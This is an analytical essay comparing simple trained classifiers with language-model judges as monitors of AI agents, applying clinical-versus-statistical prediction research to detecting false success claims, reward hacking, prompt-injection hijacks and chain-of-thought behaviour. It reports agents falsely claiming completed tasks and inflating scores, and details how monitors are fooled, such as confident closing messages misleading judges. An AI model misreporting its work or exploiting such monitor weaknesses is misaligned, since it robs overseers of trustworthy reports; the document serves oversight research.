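Much the same happens with several cues, where the signs of the weights matter much more than their exact sizes. Suppose one person scores cases as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y. They disagree about which cue matters more, yet their scores correlate .80 even if X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate .50, as a student's test scores and grades might, the two sets of scores correlate .93. But if the second person gets the direction of Y wrong and uses 2X − Y, the correlation falls to zero when the cues are unrelated.

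Goldberg's data limit how far we can take this. Equal weights on all 11 scores reached only .34, well short of the .46 for fitted weights. But a formula from Goldberg's earlier work, which adds three of the scores, subtracts two and ignores the other six, reached .44. It did so without fine weighting, but somebody first had to work out which scores to use and whether to add or subtract each one.

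A weighted sum also has to be roughly the right kind of formula, and surprisingly often it is. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. Although that formula isn't a weighted sum, a plain sum of the three cues correlated .97 with it, because more of any cue always meant a higher value, whatever the other cues were. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone, and weighted sums approximate them well.

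Noisy measurement also favors simple formulas. If students succeed only when both their ability and their motivation pass a threshold, a weighted sum of perfect measurements would predict success badly, since great ability can't make up for missing motivation. But with imperfect tests, a student just under one cutoff may really be above it, so a very high score on the other test should count for something. Dawes and Mark Gold showed that as measurement gets worse, the sharp corner in such a rule's boundary becomes a curve and then nearly a straight line. Experts may be right that the world is full of interactions and still gain little from using them, because the available data are too crude.

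### How much of the problem is noise?

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tested the effect of noise by comparing experts with two kinds of simulated judge, one that applied the same arbitrary weights throughout and one that constantly changed its weights. The study used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the ratings in their heads into an overall score. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did the job.

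The simulation combined the psychologists' seven ratings with random positive weights, either drawing one set for all candidates or drawing a new set for each candidate. It repeated each procedure 10,000 times. These are the correlations with job performance:

| Sample | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | One random set for everyone | Simple sum | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
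| Company A, 231 candidates | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Company B, 195 candidates | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Company B, 421 candidates | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

The fitted weights look a little better than they should because Yu and Kuncel scored them on the same candidates they had fitted them to. The random weights didn't have this advantage. At company B, the psychologists predicted about as well as a procedure that changes its weights with every candidate, and none of the 10,000 sets of random weights that stayed the same for every candidate did as badly as the psychologists. Poor but consistent weights therefore can't easily explain the result, provided the psychologists at least counted strengths in a candidate's favor. They may also have seen test profiles and résumés and been misled by them.

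However, each sample pools between 23 and 30 psychologists. If each applies their own policy consistently but the policies differ, their pooled scores will still look inconsistent. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to separate disagreement between psychologists from inconsistency within one. Both do the employer the same damage, but they need different remedies, since a psychologist who is already consistent doesn't need to become more so. At company A, the psychologists did nearly as well as consistently applied random weights, so not every group of experts is this inconsistent.

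Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model figures for 259 task settings from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. (The version published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008 covers 249.) On average, accuracy was .55, G was .81, Rs was .80, Re was .79 and C was only .05. Models of the people would have averaged .64. So unevenness lowered accuracy by about .09, net of whatever the models lost by leaving out C, and wrong weights lowered it by about .15. On these numbers, wrong weights are the larger fault, which doesn't quite fit the popular summary that formulas win because people are noisy.

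I wouldn't rely on the exact split, because most of the settings were laboratory tasks, and about three quarters of those had only two or three cues. Re also comes from weights fitted to the same cases, so it overstates the best attainable accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

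### When is expertise real?

Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters and intensive care nurses, who often judge well in seconds. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors people make with confidence. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn its regularities, which usually requires prompt and clear feedback. Neither condition held for the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania. Even the formula predicted failure on parole only weakly, and a prisoner could fail many months after the interview.

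Feedback may need to be more detailed than people assume. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, practice raised accuracy by .18 on average. Telling people the outcome of each case had no detectable benefit once the analysis controlled for other differences between the studies, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome helped them use the cues better.

These conditions identify good experts but don't show whether they would beat a formula. A regular environment raises Re, which helps the formula at least as much as it helps the expert. For the expert to beat the formula on the same cases, C usually has to be large, meaning that the expert knows something the weighted sum omits.

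Experts do sometimes notice things that the formula leaves out. Average C was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It was also higher when people had to find the cues themselves (.13) than when researchers supplied them (.03), probably because people who look for themselves notice things that nobody wrote down. Still, at the experts' average values, a C of .17 adds only about .06 to accuracy, and models of experts were still more accurate than the experts on average. Dawes and colleagues describe stronger cases from medicine and business, including doctors who outperformed a formula after seeing the patients in person. They recommend recording whatever the expert noticed and adding it to the formula as another cue. This is good advice when the same kind of fact comes up often, but nobody can estimate a weight for something that has happened only once.

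Such rare, decisive facts are called broken-leg cues, after Meehl's example of a person whose broken leg overrides any forecast that they will go to the cinema. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who spots one should do better than the formula on that case. But they object that these facts are rare by definition, while people tend to see them everywhere, so the false discoveries can cancel out the real ones.

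Apparent insight can also come from the way researchers record the cues. In 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping, a study in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies. The officers classified 74% of firms correctly, compared with 72% for the models of them, and 77% of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the officers. The officers had probably been giving extreme ratios sensible weight, and rescaling let the models do the same.

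### Which premises hold for a language model judge?

The explanation for the formulas' success depends on three conditions: people know which cues are useful and each cue's relationship to the outcome keeps the same direction, the outcome is roughly a sum of the cues, and the judge is noisy. Each condition could fail in AI oversight.

Some cues have an obvious direction. In the airline case, a claim of completion is more suspicious if the agent made no call that changes a record. These directions may not last, because companies replace their agents and attackers adapt. It is also unclear how much a language model judge detects beyond the listed cues. The judge can read the whole transcript, much like people in the studies where they found their own cues, so its C could be larger than is typical of human experts. C could also be close to zero if the extra material mostly adds noise to its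 judgments.

Whether a formula can simply add up its cues depends on the task. The cues interact in the airline case, but this does no harm because more claims of completion never make a false success less likely. Deleting files, however, is correct if the user asked for it and alarming if not, so the number of deletions isn't consistently a good or bad sign, and no single weight for it will work. A cue such as "deleted something without being asked" would solve this, but someone has to read the request to record it. A language model could supply that cue and let a formula combine it with the others, as the pathologists could have done with their nine ratings.

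The premise about noise looks weakest. The two judge models that Abbasi and colleagues tested nearly always repeated their conclusions. If that is typical, a formula that imitates a language model judge has little inconsistency to remove. But a judge could give the same answer every time it reads one transcript and still be swayed by irrelevant differences in wording between transcripts. Across many cases, that would lower accuracy in the same way as a clinician's changing moods.

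The lens model predicts that if a language model judge is consistent, attends to the relevant cues and gets their directions right, a formula using the same cues should beat it only narrowly, because the exact weights matter so little. If the formula wins by a wide margin, the judge might be weighting a cue in the wrong direction or reacting to irrelevant text, or the formula's labelled examples might have revealed cues that nobody would have thought to mention in the judge's instructions.

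## Where have word counts and simple classifiers beaten language model judges?

In Advani's June 2026 study of false success, a monitor built on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer service tasks absent from its training data, while the best of five language model judges reached 0.64. On a second benchmark, the figures were 0.95 and 0.54. These gaps are far too wide to come from slightly wrong weights. The first is probably real but smaller than it looks, and the second comes mostly from the judges answering a different question from the one Advani scored.

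The customer service data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Advani collected 9,876 published transcripts from agents in eight model families. A program compared each run's final database with the correct state and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures. Advani then sorted the failures by their last message, using two lists of phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 messages that matched both lists or neither. A person checked 200 of the sorted failures and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

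In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so the labels don't depend on how a message is worded. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs that ended with such a report, and in 1,425 of them the agent had reported success.

Advani trained three monitors on each benchmark. Two used word counts (on AppWorld, counts of call names), one with logistic regression and the other with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The third was DeBERTa, a small language model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same labelled runs.

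| Test (AUROC) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, random split | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| tau2-bench, agents from a new model family | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| tau2-bench, new tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| AppWorld, new tasks | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

The new-task rows are the fairest. Many agents attempt each task, so under a random split a monitor can simply learn which tasks tend to go wrong. (When the new tasks also came from a new line of business, airline or retail, AUROC fell to about 0.7 or a little below.)

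The judges got about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from tau2-bench, under several sets of instructions:

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.576 |
| The transcript without the agent's last message | 0.640 |
| The transcript and a checklist of five things to verify | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 |
| The transcript and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
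| The transcript and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.632 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved every score in this table. The other four judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) scored between 0.46 and 0.57. With so few transcripts, each figure is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, but even at 0.72 Sonnet would be well behind the monitors.

The last row is the hardest to explain, because the specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, and a judge could in principle check for each one. Advani's transcripts cut each tool result to 300 characters. If the judges read the same shortened version, they may have lacked some of the details they needed.

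### Two shortcuts in the customer service data

Telecom supplied 44% of the real successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. Advani suggests that agents make fewer false claims there because the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. A monitor that only recognised telecom vocabulary would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full data, higher than any judge's. The judges had less to gain from recognising that vocabulary because Advani balanced their sample across the three businesses. On that sample, the word-count monitor still reached 0.834. If it hadn't trained on those transcripts, telecom explains only a small part of its lead.

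The phrase lists create another shortcut. By definition, every false success ends with a claim of completion and no refusal. Advani didn't filter the real successes this way, and some of them probably end with a refusal because refusing was correct, for instance when company rules forbid a refund. A trained monitor can learn that a refusal is never a false success. A judge asked whether the agent completed the user's task may answer "no" to a correct refusal, which counts as an error.

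Advani ran two checks on the phrase lists. Removing the 30 strongest words and phrases lowered XGBoost's AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone. So the monitor doesn't depend on a handful of trigger words. But the first check used the random split, and the second gave figures close to those from that split, so the monitor may have compensated for the missing text by recognising familiar tasks. Repeating both checks on new tasks would be more convincing.

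### The wrong question on AppWorld

Advani answers worries about the phrase lists mainly with AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field. But all 200 AppWorld runs that the judges read had failed. Half of the agents had reported success and half had admitted failure. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so the right answer was always "no." A perfect judge that gave this answer with constant confidence would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 doesn't show that it judged badly.

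The monitors had an easier task, since Advani trained them to separate false reports from honest ones. Their score of 0.95 means that the sequence of calls predicts what a failing agent will report, but an operator can already read that report in the database. It would be more useful to know which of the agents that report success are wrong, and the AppWorld test can't measure this because it contains no successful runs. The evidence for word counts over judges therefore comes only from tau2-bench.

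### Do confident closings fool the judges?

Advani thinks the judges did poorly because they take a confident closing message as proof of completion. Three of the judges rated transcripts with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than transcripts with admissions of failure, whatever the actual outcome. When false successes were compared with honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually found the honest failure more suspicious.

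This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent's admission of failure is itself strong evidence that it failed. A sensible judge should be surer about those runs than about runs where the agent claims success. Removing the last message is a better test, since the judges should have improved a lot without it if confident final messages were the main problem. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.576 to 0.640 and o3-mini from 0.478 to 0.554, but Llama hardly changed and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

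In a small experiment with a similar result, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the rest of each transcript unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 transcripts that had contained explicit admissions, so confident language misled them only about a quarter of the time. The word-count monitor gave 10 of the 50 rewritten transcripts a score above 0.5. Because a failed run with a confident claim of success is a real false success, the monitor arguably got those 10 right and missed the other 40, though Advani treats the result as a similar vulnerability.

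For AppWorld, which has no closing messages, Advani proposes that judges take long sequences of actions as proof of completion. The sequence lengths only partly support this explanation. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made fewer calls than those that admitted failure (23 against 37 on average). On the hardest tasks they made more (51 against 34), so a preference for long sequences would hurt the judges there but help them on the easiest tasks.

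I think most of the tau2-bench gap comes from what the monitor learned from the labels. Its strongest cues include "refund of", "order has" and "cancelled" as well as the expected "successfully", which suggests that it learned which kinds of request tend to go wrong. A judge can't learn this from a single transcript, and the monitor can use it without noticing any particular mistake. A parole formula relies on the same sort of information, which an interviewer lacks.

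Such cues can also work when they are crude. Abbasi and colleagues used fourteen keywords to guess which tools change a record. The keywords found only 44% of the tools that an AI assistant had labeled as record-changing, but using the assistant's labels instead changed the AUROC of their logistic regression by at most 0.024.

Better instructions might still help judges a lot. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step flagged every fault of four types that left the final reply unchanged, and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt had no comparable effect. This may be partly because planted faults are easier to see than natural ones, and partly because Advani's general instructions told every judge to output only a verdict and a confidence, which conflicts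 with asking it to write out an analysis first.

### Does the monitor catch four to eight times as many?

Advani also reports that the word-count monitor finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When reviewers read the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, the monitor found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%.

These figures come from samples with very different base rates, which we can recover from the published numbers. The share of all runs that are both flagged and bad equals the flag rate times precision, and it also equals the base rate times recall. So

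base rate = flag rate × precision / recall

For the monitor at a 10% flag rate, this is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%.

| Flag rate | Monitor: recall, precision | Implied base rate | Judge: recall, precision | Implied base rate | Highest recall open to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51%, 72% | 7% | 6%, 56% | 47% | 11% |
| 10% | 72%, 50% | 7% | 13%, 58% | 45% | 21% |
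| 20% | 89%, 31% | 7% | 25%, 55% | 44% | 42% |

Both base rates match the data. False successes make up 7% of the full set (616 of 8,762 false and real successes) and 47.5% of the judges' sample (95 of 200). Flagging a tenth of the runs in the judges' sample can therefore catch at most 21% of the false successes, so on this measure the monitor would have beaten even a perfect judge by more than three to one.

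Joining the monitor's three published points into a curve gives an AUROC of at least 0.91, which fits the random split but not the 0.83 it achieved on new tasks. If its scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.83 means a recall of about 45% at a 10% flag rate and a 7% base rate. Adjusting the judge to the same base rate gives a recall of 15% to 20%, depending on the method. On new tasks, the monitor would therefore catch perhaps two to three times as many false successes as the judge, which is still a big advantage when reviewers' time is limited. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the difference in base rates doesn't affect the gap between 0.83 and 0.64.

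### Predicting behaviour from a model's reasoning

A second direct comparison concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks in which a monitor must infer something the reasoning doesn't state openly. GPT-5.2 was the judge. It received a description of the task, in some versions with a handful of labelled examples, and gave either a label or a score from 0 to 100. The team compared it with logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts and three kinds of activation probe. For most tasks, the measure was recall multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, so coin-flipping scores 0.25. They tested every method on familiar material and again on a different subject.

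The best trained method outperformed the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The clearest case was predicting whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop thinking. Qwen often solves a problem and then rechecks the answer repeatedly (13 times in one example). Given the reasoning so far, the monitor predicts whether it will end within the next 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). To get reliable labels, the team made Qwen continue from the same point 50 times and kept only the points where at least 45 continuations gave the same result. They also matched positive and negative cases by length, because longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

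All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on this task, even when trained without any mathematics. Word counts also did much better than GPT-5.2, which fell below chance after the change of subject. GPT-5.2 was strongly biased towards "yes", predicting it for 93% to 100% of cases in most versions when only half were positive. Every test case stopped just before Qwen stated an answer, so all of them looked nearly finished to a reader. Labelled examples can show which signs of finishing are misleading, although the few that GPT-5.2 received didn't remove its bias. A gap this wide is unlikely to be luck, even with only 58 test cases.

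The other wins are less impressive. One task is to predict whether the model Gemma 3 27B will issue a command to shut itself down after a user has repeatedly rejected its answers. Two of the probes scored highest, but GPT-5.2 ranked the cases about as well. The probes won because their thresholds suited the test better. Word counts, much like GPT-5.2, did only moderately better than chance.

On several tasks GPT-5.2 matched or outperformed the trained methods. It was better than word counts and most probes at telling whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, plausibly because a language model can estimate how long the reasoning should be. In another task, the prompt mentions a Stanford professor's opinion and the monitor must detect whether Qwen deferred to it. On familiar material GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and word counts 0.65. Both dropped steeply on new material, to 0.46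 for GPT-5.2 without examples and 0.40 for word counts. When the task was to predict how confident Qwen would later say it was, the trained methods beat GPT-5.2 on familiar material, but their scores collapsed on new material while GPT-5.2's fell less. No method did much better than chance at spotting unusual answers.

The score of six out of nine is therefore for trained methods as a group, and much of it comes from probes, which use information that GPT-5.2 never saw. It also doesn't measure how often trained methods win in general, because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 does badly. They write that most of the tasks don't resemble realistic monitoring, largely because language model monitors already do well on realistic tasks. A later version of the paper, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers, monitors with optimised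 prompts, and an agent with tools for inspecting the model. No method dominated, and the human reviewers often did no better than chance.

### Who had the labels?

Both comparisons can be criticised because the judges had few or no labelled cases. Ivanova and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say they don't claim that probes or word counts are "better" than language models at monitoring. An earlier version of their work, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, aptly contrasts the "artisanal" trained methods with "off-the-shelf" ones.

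The objection matters less to an operator who already has the labels and only wants the best monitor, but it matters a lot for explaining the result. The tau2-bench comparison roughly meets Meehl's rule of equal information. However, the clinicians in Meehl's studies also had years of experience, even if the feedback was poor, whereas Advani's judges had never seen the outcome of any of these tasks.

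If word-count models win because they are trained on labels, a language model trained on labels should catch up. DeBERTa did in Advani's study, finishing within 0.04 of the best word-count model on new tasks in both benchmarks. Reading words in context gave it no advantage, so the labels explain more of the gap than the simple formula does. DeBERTa is tiny by current standards, though, and it read only the last 512 tokens of each transcript, so a larger model might do better. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which fine-tuned language models consistently outperformed boosted decision trees at predicting how people judge chatbot responses, but required much more computation.

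Fine-tuning also helps judges on material they haven't trained on. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested detection of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or score without doing the intended task. They trained judges on five of six data sources and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each source in turn. Average AUROC rose for five of the six left-out sources. They didn't test word counts, so we can't tell whether a simple monitor would have gained as much.

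Results are mixed when neither the statistical method nor the judge gets labelled examples. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compares two ways of identifying which of two continuations of a text a human wrote. One uses a ready-made program to turn writing style into a list of numbers, then picks the continuation closest in style to the original. The other asks GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had also written the machine text, the style method was right 82% of the time and the judge 68%. When a Llama model had written it, the judge was right 85% of the time and the style method 81%, a difference that could be chance.

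The accuracies behind those averages vary widely by kind of writing. On podcast transcripts paired with GPT-4o's text, the style method was right every time and the judge only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. On fiction, the judge was right 96% of the time and the style method 70%. So a fixed formula can beat a judge without labels for the task, but only where the feature it measures happens to separate the two groups. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, another unfitted rule, a detector that searched for set phrases, labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

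Operators who lack labels sometimes get them from judges. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the majority vote of seven safety judges, much as Goldberg built models of clinicians from their own ratings. Their final test can't show whether the classifiers outperform the judges, because its labels describe whether the user's prompt was harmful, while the judges assess the response. A safe refusal of a harmful request is therefore still labeled "harmful".

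Adapting a classifier to a new business does not always take many new labels. When Advani moved the logistic regression between airline and retail, adding 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new business raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. The simpler model was safer here, as Dawes would have predicted, because the same additions lowered XGBoost's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, probably by leading it to fit chance patterns in the small sample.

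### Would newer judges close the gap?

The newest judge in Advani's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all five. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of judge can matter. An agent had to reconcile delivery orders, and could inflate its visible score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. The judges had to separate these attempts from honest failures whose scores were also too high. With identical inputs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.64 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.80. There were only 14 attempts to cheat, so Gemini's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93.

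A check with two rules reached 0.98 on the same runs. But the rules look for exactly the two actions that define cheating in the labels, so they had to do well. They caught none of 25 further runs that used a different trick, padding the list with extra orders. Gemini didn't flag any of these either, though it usually described the extra work correctly.

Untrained judges can do well on some kinds of misconduct. In tests by Quan and colleagues, the best of six inexpensive models detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96, and the weakest scored 0.82. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports the opposite of Advani's result: general-purpose models with carefully written instructions and no task-specific training outperformed both small trained classifiers and specialised safety models at spotting prompts meant to subvert an AI system.

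Word counts are particularly weak on that last problem because harmless and hostile prompts can share vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help writing a system prompt (an AI system's standing instructions) that resists hijacking. A logistic regression on word counts gave this request an 85% probability of being an attack. Word counts were better suited to detecting false success on tau2-bench, since a conversation's vocabulary reveals what the customer wanted and some requests go wrong more often than others.

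## Where do language model judges hold up better than trained rules?

In Meehl's broken-leg example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl treat the example as a serious argument for letting experts overrule formulas. A formula uses only the facts its builders included, and they leave out facts they rarely see. Each such fact is uncommon, but there are so many that together they could affect a good share of cases.

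Grove and Meehl reply that an expert and a formula are equally accurate on the cases where they agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies found that they aren't, so on the whole their departures must be wrong more often than right. Grove and Meehl think experts miss this because they remember the formula's mistakes they could have prevented and forget the correct forecasts they would have overruled.

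A hip cast is also much better evidence than most reasons for overruling a formula, because anyone can see it and everyone knows it keeps people at home. A parole interviewer who senses a change of heart can't be sure that it is real or that it will prevent a crime.

But the arithmetic combines all disagreements, and many of them may have nothing to do with special facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them, the expert has noticed a special fact that the formula leaves out, and is right 18 times. In the other 180, the expert has weighed the usual facts differently and is right 72 times. The expert gets 90 of the 200 cases right and the formula gets 110. Someone who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would get 126 right. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula rather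 than a ban on doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

### When the cases keep changing

Clinicians often objected that a formula from another hospital might not suit their patients. Grove and Meehl answer that a formula that beat clinicians by 20% elsewhere could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. Clinicians' own judgment has the same problem, because they also learned how to weigh evidence somewhere else.

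This defence works if the facts the formula uses are available in the new place and mean roughly the same thing there. That is usually true of age or past convictions. The assumption is less safe for AI agents, because a company can give its agent a new tool overnight, and a formula fitted last month has no weight for it. General knowledge is therefore more useful here than in a stable clinic. Just as the sociologist knows what a hip cast does without data on professors who wear them, a language model can often tell what a tool does from its name, without labelled examples.

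Abbasi and colleagues tested how much this matters for detecting hijacked agents. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs that Llama 3.3 70B wrote. It covers email, banking, web, coding and medical work, which share no tools. They tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. The main test set had 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

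Three of the five detectors are logistic regressions. The first uses ten behavioural counts, the second adds the number of calls to each tool, and the third uses TF-IDF word counts from the full text. The other two are small neural networks. One uses the sequence of tool names, and the other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step.

Abbasi and colleagues used AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, as the language model monitor and ran it on both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At each step, the model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. A single flagged step flags the whole run. The monitor was not trained on either benchmark.

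| Detector (AUROC) | Tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural counts | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behavioural and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tool names | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| Monitor on Llama (untrained) | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |
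| Monitor on Claude (untrained) | 0.817 | 0.934 | – |

On AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing. Advani's word counts lost far less in a new line of business, where they dropped to about 0.7. The last column shows that the detectors could learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks when they trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, so they failed because what they had learned from AgentDrift didn't carry over.

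The monitor's 0.93 may be slightly inflated, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. GPT-4o also produced 81% of the hijacked runs, but reweighting the runs to correct for this barely changed the results. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, agents, attack construction and definition of a hijack, so nobody can tell which difference made the trained detectors fail. The result also comes from only one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction. Still, the monitor scored at least 0.41 higher than every transferred detector, which is probably too large a gap for a well-tuned prompt to explain.

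*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of detectors for prompt injections, which are texts containing an attacker's instructions. On one unfamiliar kind of attack, two trained detectors had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.62, while a 7-billion-parameter language model with no training for the task had an AUROC of 0.909. The language model ranked cases well but missed about 80% of these attacks at its fixed threshold.

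Language model judges don't always hold up when their inputs change, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of whether a chatbot's response is harmful. They did little better than chance on responses produced by attacks on the chatbot. Such attacks can produce distorted text, unlike the harmful responses in the judges' training data. A judge trained on one kind of example can apparently fail much like a trained rule.

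### How unseen tools reversed the ranking

Abbasi and colleagues isolated the effect of new tools by hiding tool names on AgentDrift. With every name visible, adding tool counts raised the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879. That advantage disappeared when about half of the tool calls were unrecognisable (0.825 with counts, 0.830 without). With all names hidden, the version with counts fell to 0.787, below the version without them. The neural network that reads tool names had gained the most from them and also lost the most, falling from 0.936 to 0.674.

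This happens because the program rescales each count before fitting, subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. If a tool appears 0.5 times per run on average with a spread of 1, a count of 0 becomes −0.5. A run that uses only new tools has a count of 0 for every known tool, a pattern that never occurs in training. The weights turn those rescaled zeros into the same amount for every such run.

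When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain along with its tools, this amount multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. It applied equally to harmless and hijacked runs, so it didn't affect their ranking, but it pushed many harmless runs over the alert threshold. The ranking got modestly worse because the computer had chosen the behavioural weights to work alongside the tool counts, and they were less suitable on their own. The small size of this effect is in keeping with what Dawes found about weights.

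The neural network represents every new tool with the same "unknown tool" symbol. No training run contained that symbol, so the network never learned how to handle it. Its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74% when all names were hidden.

This failure has a simple remedy. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the network after randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with the unknown symbol. With every name hidden, the retrained network had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false positive rate of about 5% to 7%, and it performed no worse on familiar tools. Much of the reversal therefore came from careless preparation for new inputs and is no reason to give up on trained rules.

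The monitor also depends on tool names. With all of them hidden, its AUROC on Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765, below that of the ten behavioural counts. Those counts also came close to the monitor when whole domains were new but the benchmark stayed the same, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90 across the five domains, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for the monitor. Something besides new tools must explain why the counts were useless on AgentDojo.

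### Near-perfect scores and shortcuts

Much of the explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a cue that separates the two groups in one dataset but has little to do with the behaviour of interest. The word-count detector's score of 0.999 on AgentDrift is a clear example. The Llama model wrote each category of run from a different template, which left traces in the wording. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs and 85% of failed attacks, but in under 5% of successful ones, and it had the strongest weight towards "harmless". Removing all digits hardly affected the score, because many other words also identified the template.

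On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' wording occurred in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless ones, so a rule that takes the shortcut of looking for them has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also occurred in 95% of the runs in which the attack failed. The rule therefore detects attempts to hijack the agent, while a reviewer wants to know whether the agent obeyed. The monitor was better at telling the two apart, flagging 21% of failed attacks on Llama and 6% on Claude, compared with 31% for word counts trained on AgentDojo.

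The rule trained on the ten behavioural counts also used a shortcut, treating long tool outputs as a sign of a harmless run. In AgentDojo, hijacked runs had slightly longer outputs than harmless ones, so the cue pointed the wrong way. Dawes found that simple formulas are robust, but this depends on each cue pointing in the same direction in new data. Formulas used in clinics seldom have this problem, because a cue such as a higher number of past convictions doesn't become a good sign in another county.

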